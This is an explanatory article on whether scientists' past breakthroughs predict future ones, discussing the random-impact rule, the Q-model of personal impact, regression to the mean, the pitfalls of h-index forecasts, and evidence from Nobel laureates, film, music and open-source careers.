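# Do past scientific breakthroughs predict an individual's future ones?

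## What it means for one breakthrough to predict another

The science of science uses publication records, prizes and grants to study how scientists work and succeed. One of its oldest questions is how well a scientist's past successes predict their later work. In most of these studies, a breakthrough is a paper that ranks at the top of its author's career or its field by citations, which are references from later papers. Researchers can estimate the typical level of a scientist's later work fairly well from a long record, but they can infer rather little from a single breakthrough. Neither helps much in predicting when the next breakthrough will come.

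People who forecast artificial intelligence or want to regulate it often infer that a company will pull ahead because a celebrated researcher has joined it. A forecast or rule based on one famous result is only as reliable as the inference from that result to the next. Investors make the same inference. According to Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), at least nine AI companies reached valuations of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026. Most had no product or revenue, and the founders' past achievements were almost the only thing investors could put a price on. David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for a company with no product at a headline valuation of $5.1 billion. Such valuations are a poor guide even to what investors believe, since some of Silver's later backers could hope to resell their shares while the excitement lasted, according to Huxiu's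 *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026).

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

*Who will have more impact than others?* This question is about ranking people, and rankings in science tend to persist. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) covered 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years. Half of those in the top tenth by productivity stayed there as their careers went on, and moves from one extreme to the other happened in at most 1% of cases. The study measured productivity by how much people publish, so the result does not directly apply to breakthroughs.

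Even for a scientist at the very top of the ranking, the chance that the next work will be a breakthrough can be low. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the careers of 545 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine, and counted as a hit any paper in the top 1% of its field and year. In the four years before the prize, about 17% of the laureates' papers were hits. That is about seventeen times the rate for papers in general, but about five out of six of their papers in those years were still not hits.

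A forecaster can be right about the level of a scientist's future impact without knowing when their most important work will come. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work in chemistry late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found that this spread is normal. Under what they call the random-impact rule, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence they publish. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also separates models of how people differ from each other from models of how one person's impact changes within a career.

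A scientist's past breakthroughs may predict future ones even if the scientist isn't the cause. Someone in a rich laboratory with gifted colleagues may keep producing important papers because of the laboratory. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) recounts the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that several people tend to arrive at the same discovery and that the growth of knowledge makes it inevitable. If he was right, a breakthrough mostly reflects how far the field had advanced, not who made it. The first breakthrough may also help cause the second through cumulative advantage, in which success brings money, attention and colleagues that make further success likelier. Somebody who only wants a forecast can ignore most of this, but somebody who wants to hire the scientist, or restrict what the scientist may do, needs to consider what causes the success.

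### Ten-year citations and heavy tails

The usual measure of impact is ten-year citations, the number a paper has received ten years after publication. The fixed window gives a paper from 1970 and one from 1990 the same amount of time to be cited. Citation habits still differ between fields and periods, so Li and colleagues also divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year.

Citation counts have a heavy tail, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2020) report in their survey, *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science*, that only 1.1% to 2.9% of papers in the American Physical Society's journals had more than 50 citations, depending on the year. Researchers usually describe this pattern with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. This distribution typically appears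 when many influences multiply each other instead of adding up.

The curve that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physics papers' citations after ten years has a mean of 1.93 and a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms. On that curve, the median paper has about 7 citations, the average paper about 12, and the paper at the threshold of the top 1% about 80. The top 1% collects roughly a tenth of all citations. If a scientist has nine papers with 7 citations each and one with 80, the single success doubles the plain average, from 7 to about 14. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only about 9. Much of the disagreement about whether a star's record is exceptional arises because people have different averages in mind.

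The log-normal curve is used partly for convenience. Hou and colleagues note that it has a simpler form than other curves that fit some of the data as well or better. Curves that give similar estimates for ordinary papers can differ a good deal at the high end, where the breakthroughs are, so estimates for the rarest papers are less reliable than estimates for moderately successful ones.

### Base rates and regression to the mean

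A base rate is how often something happens in a whole group. For a top-1% paper it is 1% by definition. Evidence about a person should shift the estimate away from the base rate, and how far depends on the strength of the evidence. Li and colleagues found that in the first five years of their careers, future Nobel laureates' papers were hits about six times as often as those of comparable scientists. But a young scientist with a hit is still unlikely to become a laureate, because the base rate is so low. If, purely for illustration, one young scientist in 10,000 will win a Nobel Prize, one early hit raises the chance to about six in 10,000.

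Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one when chance played a part in it. The regression is larger when chance accounts for more of the variation. Sinatra and colleagues split the variation in the logarithm of a paper's impact into a personal factor, which they call Q, and luck that differs from project to project. They estimated the variance of the personal factor at 0.21 and of luck at 0.93. By these estimates, differences between scientists account for less than a fifth of the variation between papers.

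One can turn the split into a forecast. Take a physicist about whom one knows only that a single paper of theirs reached 80 citations, where the median is 7. The best guess for a typical next paper is about 11. If the physicist has instead written twenty papers whose typical level is 21 citations, a far less spectacular fact, the best guess is about 17. The longer record wins because the luck in twenty papers largely cancels out. (The sums assume that the personal factor stays constant over a career, which is itself open to dispute.)

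Real prizewinners show a similar pattern, though its cause is harder to pin down. Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis (2023), in *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, compared papers from the three years up to a major award with papers from three years after it. For 45 of 72 Nobel laureates, the later papers drew fewer citations. Laureates' earlier and later citation totals still had a correlation of 0.93, so their order largely held, although a few people with very high counts can raise such a coefficient. Nepomuceno and colleagues suggest several explanations for the decline, including regression to the mean, riskier projects and moves into less crowded topics. Li and colleagues also found a dip, but in their data it had gone by the fourth year after the prize, a recovery that regression to the mean alone would not produce.

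### When a prediction counts as tested

A pattern found in past careers becomes a tested prediction only when someone checks it against cases that weren't used to find it. *FAME* (2026) runs this kind of test on papers rather than people. It trains a model on papers published up to a certain date, then scores it on how well it ranks papers published afterwards. Without such a test, a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its own data, which is called over-fitting. Hou and colleagues describe a well-known model of how papers gather citations that drew this criticism. Other researchers found that it made large errors when they used it to forecast citations for individual papers, and that simpler methods sometimes did better.

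A subtler mistake is to predict a total that already includes past work, which can make a forecast look more impressive than it is. The h-index, for example, is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, and it can never go down. In *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) applied a published formula for forecasting the h-index to prominent physicists and biologists. The formula accounted for about three quarters of the variation between people 15 years ahead.

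Penner and colleagues then calculated how strongly a scientist's h-index would correlate with its later value if it grew each year by a random amount independent of earlier years. The correlation between the index after *t* years and the index *d* years later would be √(*t*/(*t* + *d*)). For a scientist 15 years into a career, looking five years ahead, that is 0.87, even though past growth doesn't help predict new growth. Penner and colleagues also built artificial careers by drawing each year's growth at random from real yearly increases. A simple forecast scored far higher on these careers than the original formula had on the real ones.

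To remove the overlap, Penner and colleagues split careers into separate five-year periods and counted, for each, only the papers published in that period and the citations they received within it. The correlation between one period and the next was low but real for prominent scientists, and much smaller for young researchers. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, concludes that forecasts of this kind have almost no reliability for people early in their careers, which is when hiring committees need them most.

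*Consistency pays off in science* (Erkol, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct comparison of one big success with a consistent record. The researchers used citation data ending in 2017 to list the top 20 scientists in physics, chemistry and medicine under several measures, then checked the lists for people who won Nobel Prizes from 2018 to 2022. Of the 22 winners they could have found, ranking scientists by their single most cited paper identified two. Their own measure, the E-index, which rewards having many well-cited papers, identified nine. That is a difference of only seven people, and even the better lists consisted mostly of scientists who had not won. Q also identified only two, although Sinatra and colleagues had found it the best guide to Nobel laureates, so the choice of test evidently matters. Still, the result for the single most cited paper fits regression to the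 mean.

### Limits of the evidence

Citation counts don't directly measure importance, because scientists cite papers partly because they used them and partly because everybody else cites them. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) presents a model in which authors pick a few papers at random and copy some of their references. The paper argues that a refined version could reproduce the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to lasting differences between people. This doesn't prove that copying causes the pattern, but it is a reason not to treat a citation count as a direct measure of talent. *SciImpact* (2026), a set of tests for models that predict scientific impact, treats citations as only one kind of impact, alongside prizes and awards for papers.

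Most samples also contain only people who stayed in science. Sinatra and colleagues had records for 236,884 physicists, but their main results concern the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years without long gaps. They acknowledge that this leaves out young scientists who left early. Omitting people who had one breakthrough and then quit can make breakthroughs look more predictive than they are, and Penner and colleagues accordingly treat their figures for prominent scientists as an upper bound. But such samples also lack the weakest records, which can have the opposite effect, because past differences between people tend to look less informative than they are when the people in a sample resemble each other.

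A scientist's record is partly a record of their colleagues' work. According to a summary on the Kellogg School of Management's *Faculty Biographies* page, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and found that teams increasingly dominate research in virtually all fields and typically produce more highly cited work than solo authors. The order of names only sometimes helps in dividing the credit. In much of biomedicine, the first author did most of the work and the last one runs the laboratory, but mathematicians and economists often list authors alphabetically, so a rule that works for one kind of list gives meaningless results for the other.

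## When the biggest success comes

Under the random-impact rule, a scientist's best paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Researchers disagree about how to divide credit within a team, but Sinatra and colleagues found that the rule held for both solo and team papers, whether credit was split evenly or unevenly. The rule gives forecasters a simple way to estimate whether a scientist has already done their best work.

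### The position of the best paper

Sinatra and colleagues started with papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists with long careers who had published at least ten papers in these journals and at least one every five years. Even among these established physicists, only 5% ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations within ten years. In the bottom fifth, each physicist's most-cited paper had 20 or fewer. These counts are lower than those in general databases because they include only citations from other papers in the same journals.

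For each physicist, the researchers divided the most cited paper's place in the sequence by the total number of papers. Kenneth Wilson, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1982, has 48 papers in the data and the 17th is the most cited, so his value is 17/48, or 0.35. The values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They would have clustered near 1 if physicists got better with practice, or near 0 if they did their best work young and then faded. The same pattern held in six other disciplines, from biology to economics. The individual careers are shown on *Career Paths*, a website that Kim Albrecht made with the research team.

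### Why most best papers come in the first 20 years

The pattern changes when careers are measured in years instead of papers, with few of the physicists publishing their most cited paper more than 20 years after their first. To test whether this reflected a decline in ability, Sinatra and colleagues kept the dates of each person's papers but randomly reassigned the citation counts among them. This removed any connection between timing and impact, yet the most cited papers fell at about the same times as in the real careers. There was no statistically significant difference between the two distributions (p = 0.70).

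The number of papers people publish at each stage is therefore enough to explain the timing. Suppose a scientist publishes two papers a year for five years, four a year for the next fifteen, and one a year for the last ten. The middle fifteen years are half of the career but produce 60 of the 80 papers. If every paper is equally likely to be the best, the best one has a 75% chance of coming from those years.

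Part of the drop after 20 years comes from how Sinatra and colleagues chose their sample. All of the physicists published for at least 20 years, but only some went on for 30 or 40, so the later decades contain fewer papers. Yearly output rose almost threefold over the careers of the physicists with the most highly cited best papers, so the drop doesn't mean that each physicist's output peaked early. When the researchers selected scientists in other ways, the peak moved, but the real and shuffled careers still matched.

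The average citations of this top group's papers also rose as their careers went on, but the shuffled careers showed the same rise, so it need not reflect growing skill. Sinatra and colleagues explain it by the heavy tail of citation counts. A year with more papers is more likely to include one of the rare, very highly cited papers, which raises that year's average.

They also looked for signs that a scientist's best paper was coming. On average, citations didn't climb gradually in the papers leading up to it, and the papers that followed weren't cited more than usual. A run of steadily improving papers is therefore not a sign that the best one is near.

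In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied about five times as many careers as the study of physicists did. They found that the timing of the biggest success was near-random among open-source programmers too, but with a slight lean towards early work. The test on physicists might have missed a lean that small.

### Earlier research on age and achievement

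Psychologists were studying the age at which people do their best work long before they had data on this scale. Harvey Lehman's classic *Age and Achievement* (1953) was part of a tradition that treated each field as having its own fixed peak age. Simonton (1988), in *Age and outstanding achievement*, reviewed a century of this research and discussed a problem he called the compositional fallacy. Totals over many people can be a poor guide to the course of any one career. For example, if few scientists are still working at 70, there will be few great discoveries by 70-year-olds, even if nobody's ability has declined.

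Simonton proposed a similar hypothesis, the equal-odds rule, decades before the random-impact rule. It holds that people produce more major works in periods when they produce more work overall, and that the proportion of major works doesn't systematically rise or fall with age. He later proposed an explanation that, according to CogSci Summaries, assumes people can't tell in advance which combinations of ideas will be fruitful, so good and bad ideas turn up at random throughout their work. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra compares producing more work to buying more lottery tickets, which gives a person more chances to win.

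Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, worked out how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work and found that the peak age has changed over time. Between work done before 1905 and work done after 1985, the average age rose by about 13 years in physics, 10 in chemistry and 7 in medicine. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed his matrix mechanics in 1925, which was not unusual at the time. For work done around 1934, 78% of physics laureates were 40 or younger, compared with 19% by 2000.

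Some of this shift is expected under the random-impact rule. When people start publishing later, all their papers come at later ages, and the best one can still fall anywhere in the sequence. Laureates who finished their training a year later did their prize-winning work about 0.3 years later on average.

Jones and Weinberg also found that theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters who had finished their training at the same age. This is harder to explain with the random-impact rule, though the rule could account for it if theorists also publish more of their papers early. Jones and Weinberg studied ages instead of full lists of papers, so their data can't be used to tell whether theorists do.

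Li and colleagues did have the lists, and the laureates in them seem to break the rule. Both their prize-winning papers and their most cited papers tended to come early in the sequence of papers they published before the prize. Li and colleagues suggest that this is a selection effect. The Nobel committees don't give the science prizes to people who have died, so someone who makes a great discovery early has more time to be recognised. Ending the sequence at the prize probably contributes too, because the committees often wait years before rewarding a discovery, so the winning paper will seldom be among the last.

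When Li and colleagues excluded the prize-winning papers, each laureate's three most cited remaining papers were equally likely to come at any point. This fits the selection explanation, but it would also fit if only the very greatest discoveries tend to come early in a career, and the two are hard to tell apart using data on laureates.

### Evidence that papers get worse with age

The strongest challenge to equal odds comes from biomedicine. Yu, Marschke and colleagues, in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million articles and found that the quality of scientists' papers declines steadily over their careers. They argue that the decline is easy to overlook because abler scientists publish for longer, which makes the older authors in a sample unusually able. This difference in ability can't explain why the physicists showed no decline, because the shuffle test compared each physicist's papers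 only with one another.

Clancy tries to reconcile the two results in *age and the impact of innovations*. In an earlier version of the biomedical study, papers from the start of a career received 50% to 65% more citations than papers from the end. But the study that introduced hot streaks, which covered about 20,000 scientists, found that a scientist's most cited paper was about equally likely to come at any point in their career. Clancy's explanation is that mid-career scientists keep producing as many good papers as before but also produce a lot of weak ones, so the average falls even though their best papers are still as good.

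This explains only part of the pattern. If every paper had the same odds of success, a period with more papers should usually have a more cited best paper. Given Sinatra and colleagues' estimate of how much luck varies, going from four papers to eight in a period should raise the typical citations of the best one by nearly half. Clancy reports only a slight rise in citations to the best papers over the first 20 years of a career. After about 25 years, both the number of papers and the citations to the best ones drop sharply. In biomedicine, at least, the odds per paper probably fall with age, and the random-impact rule is likely to overestimate the chances of scientists late in their careers.

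The answer also depends on how impact is measured. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might reveal patterns that theirs did not. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists that measured disruption. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. Younger scientists' papers tend to be more disruptive, while older scientists are better at combining ideas from previously unconnected areas. Youth is therefore more useful for predicting which scientists will overturn a field than the citation results alone would suggest.

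### The chance that the best is still to come

The random-impact rule leads directly to a forecast. Suppose a scientist has published N papers and will publish M more. Each of the N + M papers is equally likely to be the most cited, and M of them are in the future. The chance that the best is still to come is therefore

M / (N + M).

If each paper is equally likely to be a scientist's most successful, someone with 20 papers published and 5 to come has a 5/25, or 20%, chance that their biggest success is still ahead. With 50 published and 10 to come, the chance is 10/60, or about 17%. The second scientist has twice as many papers left but a slightly lower chance, because there are more past papers to beat. The chance that the very next paper is a personal best is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number already published. After 20 papers, that is a little under 5%.

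The calculation works for any distribution of citations, as long as the best paper is equally likely to be at any position. It also requires a guess about M, and uncertainty about M tends to lower the answer. If a scientist with 20 papers is equally likely to stop now or to write ten more, the expected number of future papers is five. But the chance that the best paper is still to come is the average of 0% and 33%, or about 17%, instead of the 20% it would be if the scientist were certain to write five more.

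A scientist's personal best may not be much of a breakthrough. If their most cited paper has 15 citations, a new paper with 16 would be a personal best. The formula is useful for asking whether a scientist has peaked, but a funder can't use it alone to judge how likely that scientist is to produce something important.

### When the person was chosen for a hit

The 20% in the first example is an average over everyone with 20 papers behind them and 5 ahead. The chance is higher for people whose best paper so far is easy to beat, and lower for those who have already written something exceptional. Employers, investors and journalists mostly notice the latter, so the formula will usually overstate the chance that the people they pick have yet to do their best work.

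The difference can be large. Take a physicist who has a paper with 200 citations and whose typical paper gets 20, nearly three times the median for physics. If luck varies from paper to paper as much as Sinatra and colleagues estimate, each new paper has a chance of about 0.8% of passing 200. The chance that at least one of the next five will do so is about 4%, a fifth of what the formula gives. For the chance to be 20%, the physicist's typical paper would need about 38 citations, a level that very few physicists could sustain. (These sums treat the physicist's typical level as known and the luck in each paper as independent.)

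Under the same assumptions, the star physicist still has about a one in three chance that at least one of their next five papers will get 80 or more citations, enough to put it in roughly the top 1%. For a physicist whose typical paper gets 7 citations, the chance is about 3%. So the star is far more likely than an ordinary physicist to write another important paper, but still very unlikely to match the one that made them famous. People who hire a star hoping for a repeat often don't say which of these they expect.

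### What the rule leaves open

The random-impact rule treats a career as a self-contained sequence and largely ignores what is happening in the field. Schlattmann and Vogl (2026), in *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field*, point out that studies of this kind make careers comparable by removing what is specific to a field. They study general relativity, which few physicists worked on from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s, before it revived. A forecaster with good reason to expect that revival would have known something about the timing of breakthroughs that a physicist's past papers could not show.

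The rule also allows a paper's success to be related to that of the paper before it. If every scientist's three best papers came one after another, at a random point in the career, the single best paper would still be about equally likely to fall anywhere. Li and colleagues found that laureates' two most cited papers come closer together than chance would produce. Someone who has just had a big success may therefore have better prospects than M/(N + M) implies, at least for a while.

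The rule is also compatible with very large differences between scientists. The shuffle test rearranges citation counts only within each career, so a physicist whose papers are nearly all highly cited keeps that advantage in every shuffle. Two people can both have a 20% chance that their best paper is still to come, even if one's most cited paper is likely to reach 30 citations and the other's 300. Sinatra and colleagues also needed a personal factor, Q, to account for such differences.

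## Lasting differences between scientists

Sinatra and colleagues treat Q as a multiplier on the impact of everything a scientist publishes. Q varied considerably among the physicists they studied but changed little over a career. This is the best reason so far to expect a scientist who has done well to do so again. However, Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation in impact between single papers, and nobody has established what it consists of.

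### Why luck and productivity are not enough

The simplest explanation for a distinguished career is that the scientist published a lot and got lucky. Sinatra and colleagues call their version of this idea the R-model. It assigns every paper a citation count at random from the same pool, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduces the random-impact rule because it gives no advantage to early or late papers.

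The idea that everyone's papers come from one pool does much worse at explaining how large people's successes are. Three of the physicists in the data each wrote about 100 papers, and by the researchers' estimates, their typical papers got about 25, 8 and 4 citations. If all these papers had come from one pool, luck would have largely averaged out over each physicist's 100 papers, and the three typical levels would probably have differed by less than a third.

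The R-model also failed two formal tests. Prolific scientists tend to have a more cited best paper, as one would expect if they had more draws, but the increase doesn't match the one the R-model produces. Physicists whose other papers do well also tend to have a more cited best paper. If success were pure luck, a person's other papers would be little help in guessing how good their best one was.

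In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, M. V. Simkin argues that Sinatra and colleagues did the second of these comparisons backwards. They grouped scientists whose best papers were equally successful and averaged their other papers, but he says they should have grouped scientists whose other papers were equally successful and averaged their best ones. When Simkin did the calculation both ways on simulated careers, the Q-model still fitted better than the R-model, but by much less. The published graph therefore probably exaggerates how poorly pure luck explains scientists' careers, though the three physicists with 100 papers each are hard to explain without some lasting difference between them.

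### Impact as Q times luck

The Q-model keeps the lottery but gives each scientist a personal multiplier. The ten-year citations of a paper, *c*, are

*c* = Q × *p*,

where *p* is project luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 5 gets 50 citations from a project with a *p* of 10, and only 5 from a project with a *p* of 1. A colleague with a Q of 2 would get 20 and 2 from the same projects. Anybody can write a forgettable paper, but a very highly cited one usually takes both a high Q and a lucky project.

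In the fitted model, *p* is not correlated with Q, but this doesn't establish Sinatra and colleagues' conclusion that all scientists pick their projects from the same distribution of potential. If someone consistently chose better projects than other people, all their papers would do better, and this would appear as a higher Q. "Luck" here means only what varies among one person's papers.

To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracts the average of log *p* over all papers (0.92 for the physicists), and converts back:

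Q = exp(average of log *c* − 0.92).

Suppose someone has five papers with 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 citations. The average logarithm is 2.62, which gives a Q of about 5.5. If the last paper had received 500 citations instead of 50, Q would rise only to about 8.7. In a record of 20 papers, the same tenfold success would raise Q by just 12%. (The formula is meant for long records, and Sinatra and colleagues use a more elaborate one for short ones.)

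The model also predicts how much a scientist would gain by publishing more. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 who wrote as many could expect one with 250. Doubling their output would add about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that low-Q scientists are very unlikely to have a major success by luck, however hard they work. But each gain is only a little over a fifth of the paper's citations, so publishing more is a slow way for any scientist to reach a much bigger success.

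### How much a record reveals

Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log Q, and the figure of 18% is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93). (The 0.46 given for log Q in one of their figure captions is the standard deviation, the square root of 0.21.) A project whose luck is one standard deviation above average gets about 2.6 times the usual citations, compared with about 1.6 times for a scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average.

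Luck matters less over a longer record because it partly cancels out. If one compares scientists by the average log citations of N papers each, the share of the differences between them that comes from Q is

0.21N / (0.21N + 0.93).

Statisticians call this the reliability of the record. It is also the expected correlation between a person's record and their next record of the same length. The table shows it alongside the correlation between a record and the next paper, also on a log scale.

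| Papers in the record | Reliability | Correlation with the next paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The last column rises slowly and can never exceed 0.43, even for someone whose Q is known exactly, because luck also affects the next paper. A scientist's first twenty papers therefore predict the next twenty well as a group, but are a poor guide to the twenty-first alone.

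Suppose we know only that a physicist wrote one paper 2.5 standard deviations above average, which is about 95 citations. About 0.6% of all papers do that well. The chance that this physicist's next paper will do that well is about 1.9%, three times the usual odds. The chance that at least one of their next ten papers will is about 16%, compared with about 6% for a physicist we know nothing about.

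A less spectacular record can be better evidence. Over 20 papers, about 2% of physicists would reach a level where their typical paper gets about 19 citations. A physicist at that level has about a 3% chance of getting 95 citations for their next paper, even if none of the first 20 came close.

*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) shows a similar contrast in recent data. The study scored researchers by how many highly cited papers they had in 2022, then followed them to 2025. The typical researcher with a score of one scored zero in the following years, while the 172 researchers with scores above two typically produced roughly one paper in the top 10%. In a separate comparison, researchers who had appeared in the ranking in each of the previous three years were the most likely to score again. A single success predicted little, as the Q-model would predict,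 but three years is too short to show that the differences are permanent, and successful researchers may also have had better laboratories.

Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Measures of Quality in Science*, reached a similar conclusion about record length using a different method. They sorted 6,737 theorists in high-energy physics, each with at least 25 published papers, into ten equal groups by how well their papers were cited. They calculated that, for most purposes, it would take about 50 papers to tell which group someone belonged to. About 20 to 25 were enough to identify someone in the top or bottom tenth, but people in the middle were hard to tell apart even with 50 because their citation records were so similar. Few candidates for a first academic job have 20 papers, so Lehmann and colleagues doubted that their method would be much use to hiring committees.

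### Whether Q stays the same

All these calculations assume that Q is constant. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by estimating Q separately from the first and second halves of the work of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. They then shuffled the order of each person's papers to see how much the two estimates would differ by chance. For 95.1% of the scientists, the real difference was within the range the shuffling produced.

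This test is better at detecting changes in the whole group than in one person. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone can easily make one estimate 1.7 times the other, so a scientist whose true Q rose by half in mid-career would usually look unchanged. But if many of the 823 had changed that much, far more than 5% should have fallen outside the range. When the researchers followed Q through each career in smaller steps, the estimates for about a quarter of the scientists varied somewhat more than they would if Q were constant.

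The supplement to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* fits the Q-model to another set of scientists and again finds a log-normal spread of Q. The two studies share authors, so this is only partly an independent check. The supplement also shows that a model in which a scientist's level rises for a limited time can reproduce the same differences between scientists. The Q-model's fit to those differences is therefore weak evidence that a scientist's level never changes.

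### Forecasts that look better than they are

Sinatra and colleagues also used Q to forecast the h-index. For scientists with at least 100 papers, they estimated Q from the first 20 papers and forecast the h-index at 40 papers. For 71% of the scientists, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast. The share was 81% when they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index at 70.

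These results are less impressive than they sound. If the model's uncertainty estimates were right, about 95% of the scientists should have fallen within two standard deviations. The forecasts also take the number of future papers as given, so they don't predict how much a person will publish. Half of the 40 papers in the first test and most of the 70 in the second had already appeared when the forecast was made.

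The last problem affects nearly all h-index forecasts, as Penner and colleagues showed with their random careers. The effect is large in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (Dong, Johnson and Chawla, 2016), which used data on 1.7 million computer science authors to forecast the h-index five years ahead. The full model accounted for 92% of the variation between people, but the current h-index had a correlation of 0.93 with the later one, so it could account for 87% by itself. All the other information about the author added only about five percentage points. Ten years ahead, the full model accounted for 75% and the current h-index alone for about 61%.

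Dong and colleagues also tried to forecast which papers would count towards an author's h-index five years later. Their forecasts scored 0.99 for older papers and 0.77 for new ones, where 1 is perfect. Someone hiring a scientist mostly cares about papers the scientist hasn't written yet, which are harder still to forecast. Penner and colleagues recommend separating existing papers from future ones, because a candidate's h-index can keep rising for years because of work done at a previous job.

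Penner and colleagues found that forecasts of the h-index still scored highly when they assigned each year's papers to researchers at random, so that nobody was better than anyone else at writing influential papers. They found the same effect in stock markets, where the level of a share index predicts its level 100 days later well but doesn't help predict whether it will go up or down. When they forecast the growth of the h-index instead of its level, the scores fell sharply.

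This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Q, which is an average and doesn't automatically grow with each paper. The comparison of early and late careers also used separate sets of papers, so it is better evidence for Q than the h-index forecasts are.

### Finding the Nobel laureates

Sinatra and colleagues also ranked the physicists by Q and checked how near the top the Nobel laureates came. Q placed them higher than total citations, the h-index or the citations of the best paper did, and the number of papers did worst. Q also beat the other measures when they estimated it from early papers only, which is closer to a real forecast. The results were similar for winners of the Dirac and Boltzmann medals, two other physics prizes.

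They presented the results as a curve that compares the share of laureates above each rank with the share of everyone else above it. On this curve, a list long enough to include every laureate would include only 25% of the other physicists. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, pointed out that this is misleading when laureates are so rare. Simkin estimated that the sample had 25 laureates, so that list would also contain about 734 other people. Only 5 of the 25 physicists with the highest Q had won the prize, though that is still 20%, in a sample where fewer than 1% were laureates.

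Simkin first estimated the correlation between Q and winning the Nobel Prize at 0.19, then revised it to 0.65 in *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021). For the revised estimate, Simkin assumed that the Nobel committee has a private score for every physicist and calculated how strongly Q would have to correlate with that score to give the laureates their actual ranks by Q. The result is similar to the correlation of 0.61 between chess players' ratings and their fame, measured by the number of web pages that mention them.

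Simkin concludes that influences unrelated to talent affect Q slightly more than talent does. This conclusion assumes that the committee's score measures talent perfectly. The true link between Q and talent could be stronger if the committee makes mistakes, or if it rewards one great discovery whereas a high Q reflects many good papers.

### Film, music, books and software

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They measured impact by the number of online ratings for a film or book, plays for a song, and ten-year citations for a paper. In every field the biggest hit was about equally likely to come at any point in a career, and luck accounted for more of the variation than Q did. Luck's share ranged from 51% for classical and hip-hop musicians to about 56% for astronomers.

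By these figures, Q accounts for 44% to 49% of the variation, far more than the 18% in the earlier study. The difference in fields can't explain the gap, because both studies include physics, and Q's share for physics in the later study was about 46%. Janosov and colleagues used a different database, rescaled the impact figures to compare fields, and fitted the model by another method. Any of these changes might have affected Q's share.

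If Q really accounts for 46% of the variation, the physicist with one paper 2.5 standard deviations above average has about a 6% chance that the next one will do as well, compared with 1.9% under the lower estimate. A second success of that size is unlikely either way, but a single hit would be much better evidence about a person if the higher estimate is right.

The model also fits some fields better than others. It accounted for at least 98% of how people's biggest successes grow with the number of works they produce in every scientific field, but only 59% for jazz musicians.

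Two film directors illustrate the difference between a high Q and one great success. Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any director in the data, about 1,719, because so many of his films are popular. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of only 4.8. But Curtiz died in 1962, and the ratings come from people who use a film website today, so his score depends heavily on which old films people still watch and may poorly reflect his success in his own time.

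In the most careful recent test, Ibrahim and Zaki measured the impact of open-source programmers' work by how many other packages came to depend on it. They registered their analysis in advance and ran it on two separate halves of the data. A stable personal factor accounted for about 25% of the variation in impact in each half, which is closer to the 18% for physicists than to the figures of Janosov and colleagues. However, their main analysis narrowly failed a stricter test for distinguishing a lasting factor from temporary momentum.

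They also split each programmer's works into two random halves and compared the averages. The correlation was 0.29 among people with at least three works and 0.53 among those with at least ten. As with physicists, short records are unreliable even if the differences between people are real. Among people who were active both before 2020 and after 2022, rankings in the two periods had a correlation of only 0.30.

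### What Q might consist of

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but they acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something else, such as education, current institution, gender, the size of the research community or publication habits. They checked career length, decade, discipline and co-authors and found no simple explanation. They suspect that there are several causes, and suggest that data on grants and awards might help separate them.

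A stable Q doesn't necessarily reflect talent, since spending 30 years at the same wealthy university could also produce one. Ibrahim and Zaki prefer to call their version of the factor "positional advantage" because people on software platforms judge work partly by who wrote it and where the author comes from.

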